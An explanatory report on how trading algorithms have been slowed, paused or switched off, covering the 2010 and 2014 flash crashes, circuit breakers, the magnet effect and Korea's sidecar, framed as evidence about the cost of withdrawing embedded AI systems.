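# What attempts to throttle automated trading show about the cost of shutting down embedded AI

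## Automated trading and the ways to slow or stop it

Automated trading is buying and selling in which a computer program sets the timing, price or size of orders. It includes a pension fund's program that splits one large purchase into small pieces over an afternoon, and a specialist firm's program that posts and cancels thousands of orders a second. European law defines algorithmic trading broadly. According to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, a trade is algorithmic if a program sets any single parameter of the order, even if a person approves the order before it goes out. Software that only routes orders or processes completed trades is not covered. Under this definition, ESMA calls professional trading without algorithms "an exception nowadays".

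Markets have depended on such programs for about two decades. In that time, exchanges, regulators and accidents have slowed, paused or removed them many times, so trading is one of the few fields with a public record of what happened when people lost an automated system they relied on. Understanding that record takes some knowledge of how an electronic market works.

### The order book

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of every unfilled order to buy or sell a stock, sorted by price and then by time of arrival. A trader who can wait adds an order at a chosen price, while one who wants to trade at once takes the best price on the other side. The spread is the gap between the highest price bid and the lowest price asked, and the depth is the quantity available at or near those prices.

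A market maker is a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. The main service is letting buyers and sellers trade at different times. If one person wants to sell shares at 10:03 and another wants to buy them at 10:05, the market maker buys from the first, holds the shares for two minutes and sells them to the second.

Here is the book for an invented stock worth about $20.

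| | Price | Shares from market makers | Shares from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $20.20 | 0 | 400 |
| Sell | $20.10 | 0 | 300 |
| Sell | $20.05 | 300 | 200 |
| Sell | $20.02 | 500 | 100 |
| Sell | $20.01 | 400 | 0 |
| Buy | $19.99 | 400 | 0 |
| Buy | $19.97 | 500 | 100 |

A fund that wants 1,000 shares immediately gets 400 at $20.01 and 600 at $20.02. It pays $20,016, which is $16 more than the same shares would cost at $20.00, the midpoint between the best prices. The extra cost is 8 basis points, or 0.08 per cent.

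If we remove the market makers' column and leave the rest unchanged, the fund buys 100 shares at $20.02, 200 at $20.05, 300 at $20.10 and 400 at $20.20, for a total of $20,122. Its cost above the old midpoint rises from $16 to $122, more than seven times as much, while the spread widens only from 2 cents to 5. The spread can therefore badly understate what a large buyer loses when depth disappears. A small buyer taking 100 shares pays only one dollar more than before.

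The example's invented spreads, which start at 10 basis points and end at 25, are not far from real ones. *US Market Structure Monthly* (2026), from the trading firm Virtu, reports that in April 2026 the median stock had a spread of 6.4 basis points in the S&P 500 index of large companies and 21.4 in the Russell 2000 index of small companies, excluding the first and last half hour of the day.

The assumption that everyone else stands still is unrealistic. In a real market, some traders would try to profit from the wide gap, while others would get scared and cancel their orders. Much of the cost of losing the market makers depends on which reaction is stronger, which we can't determine by arithmetic.

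### Why a fast program can quote a narrower spread

A market maker's main risk is trading with a customer who knows more. In the classic dealer model that Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published in 1985, the bid-ask spread compensates the market maker for that risk. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) treats this model as foundational to the field. A simplified version shows how speed matters.

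Suppose that news moves the value of the stock by *J* cents, and that a fraction *p* of the market maker's trades are with someone who has acted on the news before the market maker could change its prices. Call half the spread *s*. The market maker earns *s* on each ordinary trade and loses *J* − *s* on each of the others, so it breaks even when

(1 − *p*)*s* = *p*(*J* − *s*), which simplifies to *s* = *pJ*.

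Let *J* be 10 cents. A person who is slow to cancel old quotes and gets caught on a quarter of all trades must charge 2.5 cents a side, a spread of 5 cents. A program that usually cancels in time, and gets caught on a tenth of trades, can charge 1 cent a side, a spread of 2 cents. Speed lowers *p*, and competition passes the saving on. (The sum leaves out wages, capital and the risk of holding shares. Wages favour the program too, since one program can quote hundreds of stocks at once.)

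People cannot compete with automated systems on speed. Jeff Sprecher, chief executive of the company that owns the New York Stock Exchange, told Markets Media that the company's systems handled their busiest days with a median processing time of roughly 30 microseconds, or millionths of a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react, some 8,000 times as long. At these speeds the length of a cable matters, because light covers only about six kilometres of optical fibre in 30 microseconds. Trading firms therefore rent space for their own computers inside the exchange's data centre, a practice called co-location.

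The firms that pay for speed are mostly high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second and usually hold positions only briefly. Many of them are market makers. Others use their speed to trade against a market maker's outdated quote before the market maker can cancel it. Aldridge, following work by the economist Eric Budish and colleagues, describes this race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to buy speed because its rivals do, and investors end up paying for it through the spread.

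Trading costs tend to be lower where high-frequency traders make markets and higher where they trade aggressively. In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) used 2009 Nasdaq records for 120 stocks, which identify the trades involving high-frequency firms, to train a statistical model to recognise the same activity in public data. They then applied the model to 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023. An increase of one standard deviation in high-frequency market making was associated with spreads 28% lower, while the same increase in aggressive high-frequency trading was associated with spreads 38% higher. They warn against treating these figures as sharp causal effects, since fast traders choose which stocks to trade, but the direction of each association stayed the same across the fourteen years. Switching off all the fast programs in a market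 would remove both activities, so it is not obvious in advance that trading would become more expensive.

### From the floor to the data centre

Until the 1990s, people did most share trading on exchange floors or by telephone. Electronic order books then replaced the floor, and algorithms replaced the clerks who handled orders. According to Aldridge, high-frequency firms had taken over market making on most trading venues by the late 2000s.

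In the United States, high-frequency firms and market makers outside the banks account for close to 45% of all shares traded, according to O'Connor (2025) in *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined*. The share for all automated trading is at least that large, because this figure leaves out the programs that banks and fund managers run. *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026), from the exchange operator Cboe, puts average daily trading at $1.1 trillion.

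India's National Stock Exchange tracks co-located trading separately. Such trading has made up a record 43.4% of cash-market turnover in the financial year so far, according to TradingQnA's *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026). Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump* reports that algorithms of all kinds account for more than half of the exchange's cash volume, and that their share quadrupled over a decade.

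European figures are older and depend heavily on how high-frequency trading is defined. An ESMA study found that it made up 24% of the value traded under a definition that includes only firms that identify as high-frequency traders, and 43% under one that also includes other firms, such as investment banks, in the stocks where they trade that way. WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* reported the matching shares of orders as 58% and 76%. The data cover 100 stocks in nine countries in May 2013, according to a 2014 note by the law firm CMS, *ESMA*. High-frequency traders have a much larger share of orders than of value traded because they cancel most of their orders.

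These percentages don't measure dependence, because a firm can trade a great deal without anyone needing it. Speed also matters little in some trading. The French regulator, the AMF, found that about a third of turnover in the shares of France's largest companies happens in the closing phase of the day, which centres on an auction that fills orders together at one price.

Supervision is a clearer case of dependence. Fortune (2025) reported that Lynn Martin, president of the New York Stock Exchange, told a conference the exchange had handled 1.2 trillion messages (orders and matches) on a peak day in April 2025. That is around 50 million a second over the six and a half hours of regular trading. Such days are still rare, and *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (Basar, 2026) reported only the third day above a trillion in the exchange's history. Martin said the exchange uses AI to watch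 for misconduct because people cannot keep up. On a day that busy, the exchange has no team of human watchers to fall back on.

### The ladder of interventions

Authorities and firms have six broad ways to restrain trading programs. The table runs from the mildest to the most severe.

| Intervention | Who can act | How fast | What stays running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow everyone | An exchange, with its regulator's approval | Months to introduce, then automatic on every order | Everything, very slightly later |
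| Charge for messages | An exchange, sometimes under a legal duty | Weeks or months, through the price list | Everything, though firms may post fewer orders |
| Pause one stock | The exchange, usually through a preset price limit | Under a second | Every other stock |
| Disconnect one firm | The firm itself, its broker or the exchange | Seconds, once a limit trips or a person decides | Every other firm; the disconnected firm still owns whatever it held |
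| Halt the market | Exchanges under a common rule, or a government | Under a second by rule, longer by decision | Settlement of earlier trades, and markets abroad |
| Ban a class of trader | A regulator or a legislature | Weeks to years | Everyone else, for as long as the ban lasts |

The mildest way to slow automated trading is to delay orders very slightly. IEX, a US exchange, holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds. Another, NYSE Amex, introduced a round-trip delay of 700 microseconds in July 2017. Nobody trading by hand could notice either delay, but Ibikunle and colleagues estimate that the Amex delay reduced aggressive high-frequency trading in Amex-listed stocks by 2.8% relative to its earlier average, and high-frequency market making by 4.6%. The delay therefore seems to have had a larger effect on the firms that keep spreads narrow. Taiwan's exchange slowed trading much more.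 It matched orders in periodic auctions, 25 seconds apart in 2010 and 5 seconds apart by 2014, and moved to continuous trading only in 2020.

A German law of May 2013 requires exchanges to charge for excessive use of their systems and traders to keep their orders in reasonable proportion to their trades, according to Eurex's *High-frequency trading*. Since April 2014, firms on the Frankfurt exchange have also had to label the algorithm behind each order. The label does not slow trading, but without something like it, a supervisor who wants to stop one misbehaving program may have to stop the whole firm from trading.

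US exchanges added trading pauses for single stocks after the crash of May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Disconnecting a single firm relies heavily on controls inside that firm. ESMA expects firms to run "hard blocks", which stop any order beyond a set price, size or message count and cannot be overridden by a trader at the desk. It also expects a firm that rents its algorithm from a supplier to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

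The ranking by severity leaves out how long each intervention lasts, how fast it acts and how much of the market it covers. A market halt stops everyone, usually for minutes or hours, while a ban stops a few firms permanently, so the halt is arguably the milder of the two. Some interventions work in under a second because people agreed on the trigger beforehand, but those that require an official to weigh the case take longer. According to Cboe's figures, slightly more than half of US share volume traded away from the exchanges in 2025, so a brake that a single exchange applies to its own order book does not affect most of the market, and traders who dislike it can go elsewhere.

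### Why the record bears on AI

Trading programs are embedded systems, meaning automated systems that other people and systems rely on for their ordinary work. AI models are becoming embedded in the same sense in software development, offices and hospitals, and their developers or a government may one day need to withdraw a widely used one, briefly or for good. Few such withdrawals have happened so far, but trading programs have been slowed or stopped many times, at every level of severity. Exchanges record each order and trade to a tiny fraction of a second, so researchers can compare trading costs before and after a stop. Some of the stops had causes unrelated to the state of the market, such as a hardware failure. These stops are natural experiments, because what changes after them is probably the effect of losing the programs.

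The comparison between trading programs and embedded AI has weak points. A market-making program does one narrow job, and a rival's program can often do the same job a moment later. Removing it widens the spread, which is easier to measure than the effect of a delayed diagnosis or a stalled software project. Estimates based on trading therefore need to be checked against cases in which AI models themselves went out of use.

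The question is how much is lost when an automated system is withdrawn after other people have come to rely on it, who bears the loss, and how long it lasts. The size of the loss depends on how suddenly the system stops, how much of it stops at once, and how good the fallback is. The fallback is whatever does the work while the system is off, though less well or at greater expense.

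## Flash crashes and the sudden retreat of trading programs

In a flash crash, prices collapse and recover within minutes, usually without news large enough to explain the move. Such a crash can be an unplanned withdrawal of trading programs. Trading firms build in safety checks that switch their programs off when prices move too fast. If many firms' checks trip together, a market can lose most of its buyers in seconds, even though no exchange or regulator decided to stop it.

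The best-documented case is the US crash of 6 May 2010, which involved two markets. One was for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index and which trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The other was for the shares in that index, which trade on many competing exchanges. Arbitrage programs connect the two markets by buying the future and selling the shares when the future becomes cheap relative to the shares, so heavy selling of the future spreads to the shares almost at once.

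### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

About five months later, staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint reconstruction of the day. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the reconstruction's main passages.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, in an already volatile market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly it completed the order.

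High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and then, with few other buyers around, they traded heavily with one another. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, which the regulators' staff compared to a game of hot potato. This trading may also have accelerated the original sale, because the selling program was set to sell 9% of trading volume, and a contract passed between two fast traders counted as much as one bought by a pension fund. Between 2:41 and 2:44 high-frequency traders bought and sold nearly 140,000 contracts, and 9% of that is about 12,600.

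By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained in the book, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. At its average pace up to then, the program would have used up those orders in about 24 seconds. The exchange's system paused trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price stabilised and began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling. Firms that normally stood ready to buy them used programs that paused when prices moved past preset limits, and a person then had to decide whether to restart them. The regulators' staff interviewed many of these firms and reported that managers worried that the prices were data errors, that their losses or holdings were near internal limits, and that the exchanges would later cancel some of the trades. Some firms came back with wider spreads or smaller orders, and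 a significant number left the market completely. Others fell back on trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could cover only some of their usual stocks.

With the real buy orders gone, sell orders reached stub quotes, which nobody expected to trade. A market maker who had to keep a quote in the book but did not want to trade could comply by offering to buy at one cent or sell at $100,000. Many of the orders that hit these quotes were private investors' stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell at the best available price once a stock falls to a chosen level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08, the E-mini and most shares were almost back where they had started.

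After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled trades made at prices more than 60% away from the pre-crash price. Suppose a stop-loss order sold 100 shares of a $40 stock at $20. The sale would have stood, because $20 is only 50% below $40, and the investor would have lost $2,000. If the order had sold at $10, the exchanges would have cancelled the sale and the investor would have lost nothing.

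The cancellations also penalised firms for buying during the crash. A firm that bought those 100 shares at $10 and resold them at $20 lost the purchase to cancellation but still had to honour the sale. To do so, it had to buy replacement shares at around $40, for a loss of $2,000. The firms did not know that afternoon which trades the exchanges would cancel, so staying out was reasonable.

The damage was small relative to all trading. The regulators' staff calculated that more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. The losses fell heavily on the few people whose orders arrived while buyers were missing.

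### Why five seconds helped in Chicago

The futures exchange's pause, called Stop Logic, deals with chains of stop-loss orders, in which each forced sale lowers the price and triggers the next order. If such a chain would move the E-mini price by more than six index points, about half a per cent at the time, the system halts trading before the chain can run. During the halt, traders can still enter, change and cancel orders. The market then reopens with an auction at a single price, as it does at the start of each day.

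CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing orders, and with the rally in shares that followed. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and prices might have recovered anyway. However, the mutual fund's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell after the pause, more than it had sold before it. The program sold them over roughly the next six minutes while the price was rising, so the main change was on the buying side.

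The pause covered one contract, which traded on only one exchange. Every trader knew that the pause would end after five seconds and that the auction would combine everyone's orders, so no buyer had to go first. The firms' own pauses in the share market did not end at a common time, so a manager who switched a program back on early risked being the only buyer for everyone else's sell orders, and was probably better off waiting for someone else to try first.

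### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues examined how much of the futures crash came from fast traders leaving. They used the exchange's confidential record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which covered more than 15,000 accounts. Each entry listed the account codes, the time to the nearest second, and which side had traded against an order already in the book.

The researchers identified intermediaries by how accounts traded over the three days before the crash. An intermediary had to trade at least ten contracts on one of those days, finish each day with a position averaging no more than 5% of its trading volume, and stay very close to that position throughout the day. The researchers labelled the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders, and the others, about 189 on an average day, market makers. Because they did not use data from 6 May to sort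 the accounts, an account that traded differently during the crash stayed in its original group.

The 16 high-frequency accounts traded at least two-thirds more contracts on 6 May than on the earlier days. Their share of volume fell from 34.2% to 28.6%, but total volume more than doubled. The researchers also estimated, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. They found no significant overall change for high-frequency traders while the price was falling, but they did find one for the slower market makers, some of whose accounts did not trade at all that day.

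The fast programs in Chicago kept trading rather than switching off, but they had always kept their positions small. High-frequency traders' combined position stayed below about 4,000 contracts on all four days, and the market makers' below 1,500. During the fall, large investors sold about 34,000 contracts more than other large investors bought. The high-frequency traders and market makers could not have absorbed that even if all of them had stayed and bought up to their usual limits. Other accounts bought most of these contracts, and many of those accounts probably belonged to arbitrage firms that were selling shares at the same time.

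The fast traders did not steady the market when they stayed in it, either. On the days before 6 May, they made about 34% of the purchases that took an existing sell order, but 58% of those in the last 100 contracts traded before the best selling price rose. They were buying the last contracts on offer at the old price. They did much the same when prices fell, and the pattern on 6 May was similar.

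The study's main limitation is that its data contain only completed trades. A firm that cut its standing buy orders by 90% but kept trading would still look active. The depth figures show that these orders had almost vanished by 2:45:28, but trade records cannot show how many the fast programs had cancelled and how many sellers had filled. The study also covers only futures, but the firm-level pauses that the regulators' staff described did most of their damage in shares.

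### Other explanations of the crash

CME Group told regulators in a submission that its markets had worked properly. It counted 5.7 million contracts traded in the June E-mini that day, about 1.6 million of them in the hour that included the crash. The mutual fund's whole order was less than 5% of that hour's volume. The order therefore seems too small to have caused the crash alone, but volume is a poor guide to how large an order a market can absorb when much of it comes from fast traders trading the same contracts among themselves.

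In a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found signs that arbitrage between trading venues had broken down, which left a large seller dependent on the buyers in one venue. They reported in INSEAD Knowledge that prices of the same stock had drifted apart across venues just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were also the first to crash. They call their evidence suggestive. It is compatible with the finding that arbitrage firms probably absorbed much of the selling, if those firms did so for most of the fall and then stopped near the end.

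A market may lose depth when arbitrage programs shut down, even if every market maker stays. Suppose five exchanges each hold buy orders for 1,000 shares near the current price. With arbitrage programs running, someone who sells 3,000 shares on one exchange can in effect reach all 5,000. Without them, the same sale uses up the local orders and the remaining 2,000 shares sell at lower prices, while buy orders for 4,000 shares on the other exchanges go unfilled.

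US prosecutors later blamed part of the crash on Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London. He had tried to push the price down by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. But he had used the tactic on many other days without causing a crash, so at most it added to the pressure on a market already short of buyers.

### The Treasury market on 15 October 2014

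Flash crashes have since happened in other markets with fast electronic trading, including sterling in October 2016. The most useful comparison is the market for US government bonds, which Liberty Street Economics' *Just Released* (2015) put at $12.7 trillion at the time. Between 9:33 and 9:45 on the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year bond fell by about 16 basis points and then returned to its earlier level. Bond yields fall when prices rise, and this drop corresponds to a price rise of roughly 1.4%, which is very large for this market. According to the law firm Proskauer, the yield moved within a range of 37 basis points that day but closed only 6 below its opening level.

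The U.S. Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), which gives the findings of five US agencies, identified no single cause. High-frequency firms kept quoting and trading through the twelve minutes, on a day of record volume, but offered much smaller quantities than usual. The banks retreated further. Treasury & Risk's *Banks Called Out for Treasuries Volatility* (2015) reported that they offered little or nothing for sale for about six minutes. High-frequency firms also often traded with themselves, which can happen when one firm runs several uncoordinated programs. Such trades add to volume without adding a buyer or a seller, so volume was again a misleading sign of the market's health.

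No bond traded at a price as extreme as a cent or $100,000, probably partly because the fast firms kept some orders in the book, so buyers could still find sellers at prices close to the last trade. But the Treasury market also had few private investors with stop-loss orders, and no stub quotes for those orders to hit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fast firms' orders.

### How prudent stops add up to a shutdown

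A simplified market shows how one firm's pause can lead others to pause. Ten firms are buying from a steady stream of sellers. With all ten active, each minute of selling lowers the price by 1% of its starting level. The fall is inversely proportional to the number of active firms, so with five it would be 2%. Each firm has a check that switches its program off once the price has fallen by a set total. Two firms have set theirs at 1%, two at 2%, and so on up to 5%.

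| Minute | Firms buying | Fall during the minute | Total fall | Firms that then switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.25% | 2.25% | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.67% | 3.92% | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.50% | 6.42% | 4 |

After four minutes, no buyers are left. If all ten firms had kept buying, the same selling would have lowered the price by only 4%. The two firms with a 5% limit stopped buying because the other firms' departures made the price fall further.

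Each of these firms has a good reason to leave. A manager watching a 3% fall can't tell whether the cause is bad data, real news or other firms leaving, and a program that keeps buying on a wrong guess can quickly lose a lot of money. Staying also becomes more dangerous as others leave, because each remaining firm has to buy two and a half times as much in the fourth minute as in the first. If a firm raised its own limit to help the market, it would buy more of what was being sold and its rivals would buy less.

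Each firm can test its own check and confirm that it works as intended. But the shutdown depends on how the limits are spread across all ten firms, which no single firm knows. If all the limits were 5%, four minutes of selling would trip none of them, but a fifth minute would trip all ten at once. Firms in the model also have no way to return, because the first one back would face all the selling alone.

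## Circuit breakers that pause a stock or a whole market

A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move beyond a set limit. Firms' own safety checks trip one by one, but a circuit breaker makes everyone stop and resume together. The pause harms people who urgently need to trade, because nobody can trade until it ends.

US exchanges adopted a market-wide circuit breaker in 1988, the year after a crash in which the Dow Jones index of large companies lost 22.6% in a day. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020), the breaker tripped only once before 2020, on 27 October 1997.

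### The US market-wide halt

The current rule compares the S&P 500 with its previous day's close. The table shows the three levels for a previous close of 5,000.

| Fall | Index level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 4,350 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | 4,000 | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The first two halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. After a 7% halt, the index can cross the 7% line again without halting trading, and traders know that the next halt won't come before 13%.

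When the index crosses a trigger level, every US exchange stops trading shares and share options. Traders can still send orders, which collect in the order book. After 15 minutes, each stock's listing exchange matches the waiting orders in a single-price auction, and ordinary trading resumes. The pause gives sellers access to buyers who arrive during those 15 minutes, rather than only those present at the moment they would otherwise have sold.

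### Price bands for single stocks

A single stock can collapse while the index barely moves. Since the 2010 crash, US exchanges have had a second mechanism for this, called Limit Up-Limit Down. It sets a moving band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band extends 5% either way for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones.

If a large company's stock has averaged $40, its band runs from $38 to $42, and no exchange may carry out a trade below $38. If the lowest asking price drops to $38, the stock enters a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds. Trading carries on if, within that time, buyers take all the shares offered at $38 or the sellers cancel their orders. Otherwise, the listing exchange declares a five-minute trading pause everywhere, followed by an auction. A new band then forms around the new price.

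Under this rule, the investor whose stop-loss order sold a $40 stock at $20 in May 2010 would have sold at $38 or waited for the auction. The limit state also gives fast programs a chance to fill a brief gap in the orders and avoid a five-minute trading pause.

### When the pauses multiplied: 24 August 2015

On the morning of 24 August 2015, the S&P 500 fell a little over 5%, too little to trip the market-wide breaker. But the bands on single securities triggered more than 1,200 pauses in about 470 stocks and funds, most of them in exchange-traded funds. Such a fund holds a basket of shares, and its own shares trade on an exchange like a stock. Market makers use arbitrage to keep its price close to the value of the basket.

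That morning many of the underlying shares had opened late or were paused. Suppose a fund holds ten stocks in equal amounts and three of them are not trading. If each of the three could reopen anywhere between its last price and 10% below it, the fund's value is uncertain by 3%. A market maker who normally quotes a spread of a few basis points now needs one of about 300, and can't sell those three stocks to offset the risk. Many market makers reduced their trading. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly traded about 25% below its previous close, although the index had fallen by only about 5%.

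Pausing the fund didn't help much, because buyers were staying away for lack of prices in other securities. When trading resumed, the price band formed around the new low price and often triggered another pause. Some pauses also came while the price was recovering, and held off the buyers who were pushing it back up. The exchanges later agreed on common reopening rules that extend a pause if the auction can produce only a price far from the last price.

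Each pause worked as designed for its own stock, but the damage came from the links between securities.

### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first day, and again on 7 January. On 7 January it reopened at 9:57 after the first halt and reached the second limit about three minutes later, so investors could trade for only about a quarter of an hour that day. *Managing Excess Volatility*, by Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, counts these events as two triggers in the breaker's first four days. The authorities dropped the mechanism from 8 January.

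Critics at the time blamed the low thresholds and the small gap between them. In the United States, a market that reopens after a 7% fall can drop another six percentage points before the next halt, which also lasts 15 minutes. In China, a further drop of two points ended trading until the next day. An investor who feared needing cash that day therefore had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed at 9:57, whatever the shares were worth.

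### The four US halts of March 2020

The modern US breaker had its first real test as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The times below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges prepared at the SEC's request.

| Date | Start of halt | After reopening | S&P 500 at close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | Recovered to 5.5% down, then fell | 7.6% down |
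| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Recovered a little, then fell | 9.5% down |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | Opened lower, recovered, fell late in the day | 12% down |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | Fell further, then rallied | 5.2% down |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which it had halted. Its decline never reached 13%, though, and trading resumed on schedule each time. The halt on 16 March came one second after the opening bell, before the great majority of S&P 500 stocks had completed their opening auctions, so in practice it delayed the start of trading for those stocks.

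The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so they were judging a mechanism that many of them ran or used. An academic paper, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, used trade records and a comparison group to separate the halts' effects from those of the panic. It found that volatility and spreads rose immediately after reopening, which made trading more expensive for a while. Trading volume also rose, with more buying of the stocks that had fallen furthest, which suggests that the halts brought buyers back.

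### The magnet effect

If traders expect a halt, some will sell before it starts, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest theoretical account. It compares the same hypothetical market with and without a breaker, and traders in it sell early for a reason other than panic.

Investors in the model disagree about what shares are worth. The optimists borrow money to buy more of them, which is tolerable as long as they can sell quickly if the price drops. They can't sell during a halt, and a further fall could leave them unable to repay, so they have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money before the halt begins. Only the pessimists are left to buy, and they will pay less. Since everyone can foresee this, the price starts to drop before a halt is certain.

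Expecting a halt can help cause one. In a simple example, an index closed at 100 yesterday, and trading halts if it falls to 93. Bad news arrives that would lower the index to 95 without a breaker. If a halt were certain, the pessimists would have to buy all the shares and would pay only 90. The more likely traders think a halt is, the further the price falls from 95 toward 90.

1. At 95, traders put the chance of a halt at 20%. The index should then be worth 95 minus a fifth of the 5-point gap, so it drops to 94.
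2. At 94 the limit is closer, and traders raise the chance to 40%. The index drops by two fifths of the gap from 95, to 93.
3. At 93 the halt begins.

The news alone accounted for five points, and the expectation of a halt added the two that triggered it. The real model works out prices and probabilities together instead of in steps, but the direction is the same. Volatility and trading activity both jump as prices near the limit. Whether investors are worse off overall depends on why they trade. According to the version of the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker can do good if much of the trading is irrational speculation, and harm if people trade mainly to share risk.

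The halt in the model lasts for the rest of the day. A 15-minute halt leaves borrowers exposed for much less time, so its pull should be weaker, and a two-minute halt should have hardly any. China's second-stage halt was close to the one in the model, but America's 7% halt is fairly different.

The evidence is mixed. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues report that their data support the model. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy found that large price falls appeared to accelerate towards the threshold before the four halts of March 2020. But WFE, the international trade body for exchanges, studied the same halts with detailed trade and quote data and found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before them rather than rushing to sell. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found that neither volatility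 nor the chance of a fall in Chinese index futures changed as a halt drew near, although sudden price jumps became more likely.

The four market-wide halts in March 2020 are weaker evidence about the magnet effect than their number suggests. Before three of them, index futures had already fallen overnight to their own 5% limit, and the share market then tripped within six minutes of opening, which left little time for the approaching halt to draw prices towards it. Only the 18 March halt followed a slide during normal trading, which lasted about two hours. Any market that reaches a 7% fall must have been falling fast shortly before, so a steep fall alone doesn't show whether the magnet effect or bad news caused it.

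Daily price limits on individual Chinese stocks offer a clearer case. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, found that large investors as a group pushed stocks up to the daily maximum and sold them at a profit the next day. Those investors were exploiting the limit, whereas the borrowers in the model are trying to escape a halt.

### What happens while a market is paused

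Economic theory predicted that when one exchange paused a stock, trading would move to its rivals. Some theorists worried that the selling would then destabilize prices on a smaller market. *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?*, by Clapham, Gomber and Panz, tested this prediction on the stocks of Germany's 30 largest companies, using data from January 2011 to September 2015.

When a stock's price moves sharply, Xetra, the main German trading system, replaces continuous trading in that stock with an auction. The auction lasts two minutes plus a random extension of up to 30 seconds, which makes the exact ending hard to exploit. Three rival venues had no such rule and stayed open during these auctions. One study examined 2,337 of these interruptions, after excluding those that overlapped or fell close to scheduled auctions.

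| The three rivals combined | 15 minutes before | During the pause | 15 minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value traded per minute | €320,000 | €40,000 | €350,000 |
| Spread, in basis points | 10 | 41 | 11 |
| Depth near the midpoint | €290,000 | €50,000 | €250,000 |

When Xetra paused trading, trading on its rivals fell by 86%, and Xetra's share of the remaining trade still rose from 66% to 79%. Buying €10,000 of shares from a rival during the pause cost about €20 above the midpoint, compared with the normal €5. Most people evidently waited the roughly two minutes for the pause to end.

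High-frequency market makers are the most likely explanation. A firm quoting on a small venue takes its prices from the large one and sells there what it has just bought. When the large venue is in auction, the firm can do neither, so it stops quoting everywhere. The shift towards Xetra was stronger where high-frequency activity was higher, although the researchers had to infer that activity from the number of orders per trade. The three smaller venues were therefore a much poorer fallback than they looked, because the programs quoting on them all relied on Xetra.

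Xetra itself recovered quickly. In the 15 minutes after a pause, its volatility was 23% lower than before the pause, though its spread was 6% wider and its depth 11% lower. Some of the drop in volatility would be expected anyway, because pauses begin when prices are most volatile.

Studies of other markets disagree about whether a pause calms trading. In *Managing Excess Volatility*, Clapham and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to differences in how exchanges design their pauses. They also note that most of the studies cast doubt on whether pauses reduce volatility at an acceptable cost. On Nasdaq, for example, volatility and spreads rose after short halts, and rose less after halts that lasted until the next day. A pause may still help traders find a new price, even if volatility and spreads rise for a while afterwards.

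### Pausing only the programs: Korea's sidecar

South Korea has a milder brake, the sidecar, which pauses program trading but lets people keep trading. Lee (2026) explains in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* that it dates from 1996 and is meant to keep a sharp move in index futures from spreading to shares through program trading. On the main market, KOSPI, it takes effect when the futures contract has moved at least 5% and stayed there for one minute. Program orders in the direction of the move then stop for five minutes. Ordinary orders from individual investors and futures trading continue.

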